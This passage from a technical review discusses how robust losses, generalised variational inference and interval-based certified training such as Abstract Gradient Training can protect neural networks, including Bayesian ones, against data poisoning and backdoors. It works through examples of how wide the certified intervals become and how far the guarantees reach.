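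*Generalized Variational Inference* (Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas, 2019) places robust losses in a wider framework that lets users separately choose the loss, the divergence that holds the posterior near the prior, and the family of distributions to search. Users can change the loss to protect against bad data and the divergence to protect against a bad prior.

Their BNN experiments changed only the divergence and kept the ordinary log-likelihood, so they provide no evidence about corrupted data. The best predictions came from posteriors somewhat narrower than those of standard variational inference. They used a robust loss only on deep Gaussian processes, which stack several Gaussian processes in layers. *Robust Deep Gaussian Processes* (2019) also uses a robust loss on these models.

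Recent work on robust losses has moved to ordinary networks. In *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences*, Ghosh and Jana (2026) train regression networks with single-valued weights and extend the theory to activation functions with kinks, such as ReLU. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to train BNNs with a robust loss and test them against deliberate poisoning.

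A bounded loss gives a simple guarantee for the exact generalised posterior. If the loss on one example can vary by at most $R$, replacing that example changes the posterior probability of any set of networks by a factor of at most $e^{2R}$. For two classes and $\beta=0.4$, $R$ is 3.5 and the factor is about 1,100, which is far too large for the guarantee to be useful.

### Bounding every network an attacker could produce

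A stronger guarantee would cover the whole training process. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, compute an interval for each weight that contains every value the weight could have after training on poisoned data. The attacker may alter up to $n$ examples in each batch. The method, called Abstract Gradient Training, follows the ordinary training run:

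1. Start with an interval of zero width at each weight's initial value.
2. For every example in a batch, bound the gradient over all weights in the current intervals, both with and without poisoning.
3. For each weight separately, assume that the attacker alters the $n$ examples that can move it furthest.
4. Lower the bottom of the interval using the largest possible gradient, and raise the top using the smallest.
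5. After training, use bound propagation to check whether all networks in the final intervals make the same prediction.

If the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, training must also clip the gradients, because one extreme example could otherwise move a weight by any amount.

The intervals are valid but often much too wide. For example, with a single weight $w$, loss $\tfrac12(w-y)^2$, a learning rate of 0.1 and no further poisoning, each training step brings any two starting values 10% closer together. But the method updates the bottom of the interval using the gradient at the top, and vice versa, so the interval grows by 10% per step. After 50 steps, the true difference is 0.5% of its original size, while the interval is 117 times its original width.

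Useful guarantees therefore require short training, large batches and small networks. In the most realistic test, Sosnin and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layers of a network that separates normal from abnormal retinal scans, using batches of 6,000 images. Half of each batch showed a disease new to the network. When the attacker could only change labels, the guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy with up to about 600 wrong labels per batch, a fifth of the new disease's images.

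The guarantee against backdoors was much weaker because it also has to cover the trigger at prediction time. Even without poisoning, an input change of 0.009 lowered the guaranteed accuracy under a backdoor to below 50%. On MNIST with flipped labels, the method never beat an older defence that trains 3,000 networks on separate parts of the data and takes a vote. But the method leaves the training algorithm unchanged and usually takes less than twice as long as normal training. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) obtains tighter intervals with mixed-integer programming, an exact but slow optimisation method, and extends the guarantees to deleted data and privacy.

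These certificates cover networks with a single value for each weight. Bayes by Backprop also uses gradient descent, so one could in principle track intervals for the mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ of every weight. The gradient would include a KL term containing $1/\sigma$, so the bounds would become infinite if the interval for $\sigma$ reached zero. Training also draws new random noise at each step. A developer could fix this noise in advance, but the certificate would then hold only for that training run.

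Certifying the averaged prediction would be a further step, because the bound would have to hold for every combination of means and spreads in the final intervals. BNN-DP already bounds this average for fixed means and spreads, and would need to be extended to ranges of both. HMC would be even harder to certify, because a tiny change in the data can change whether it accepts a sample, and the bounds would have to cover both outcomes. The intervals would also widen with each of HMC's many gradient steps.
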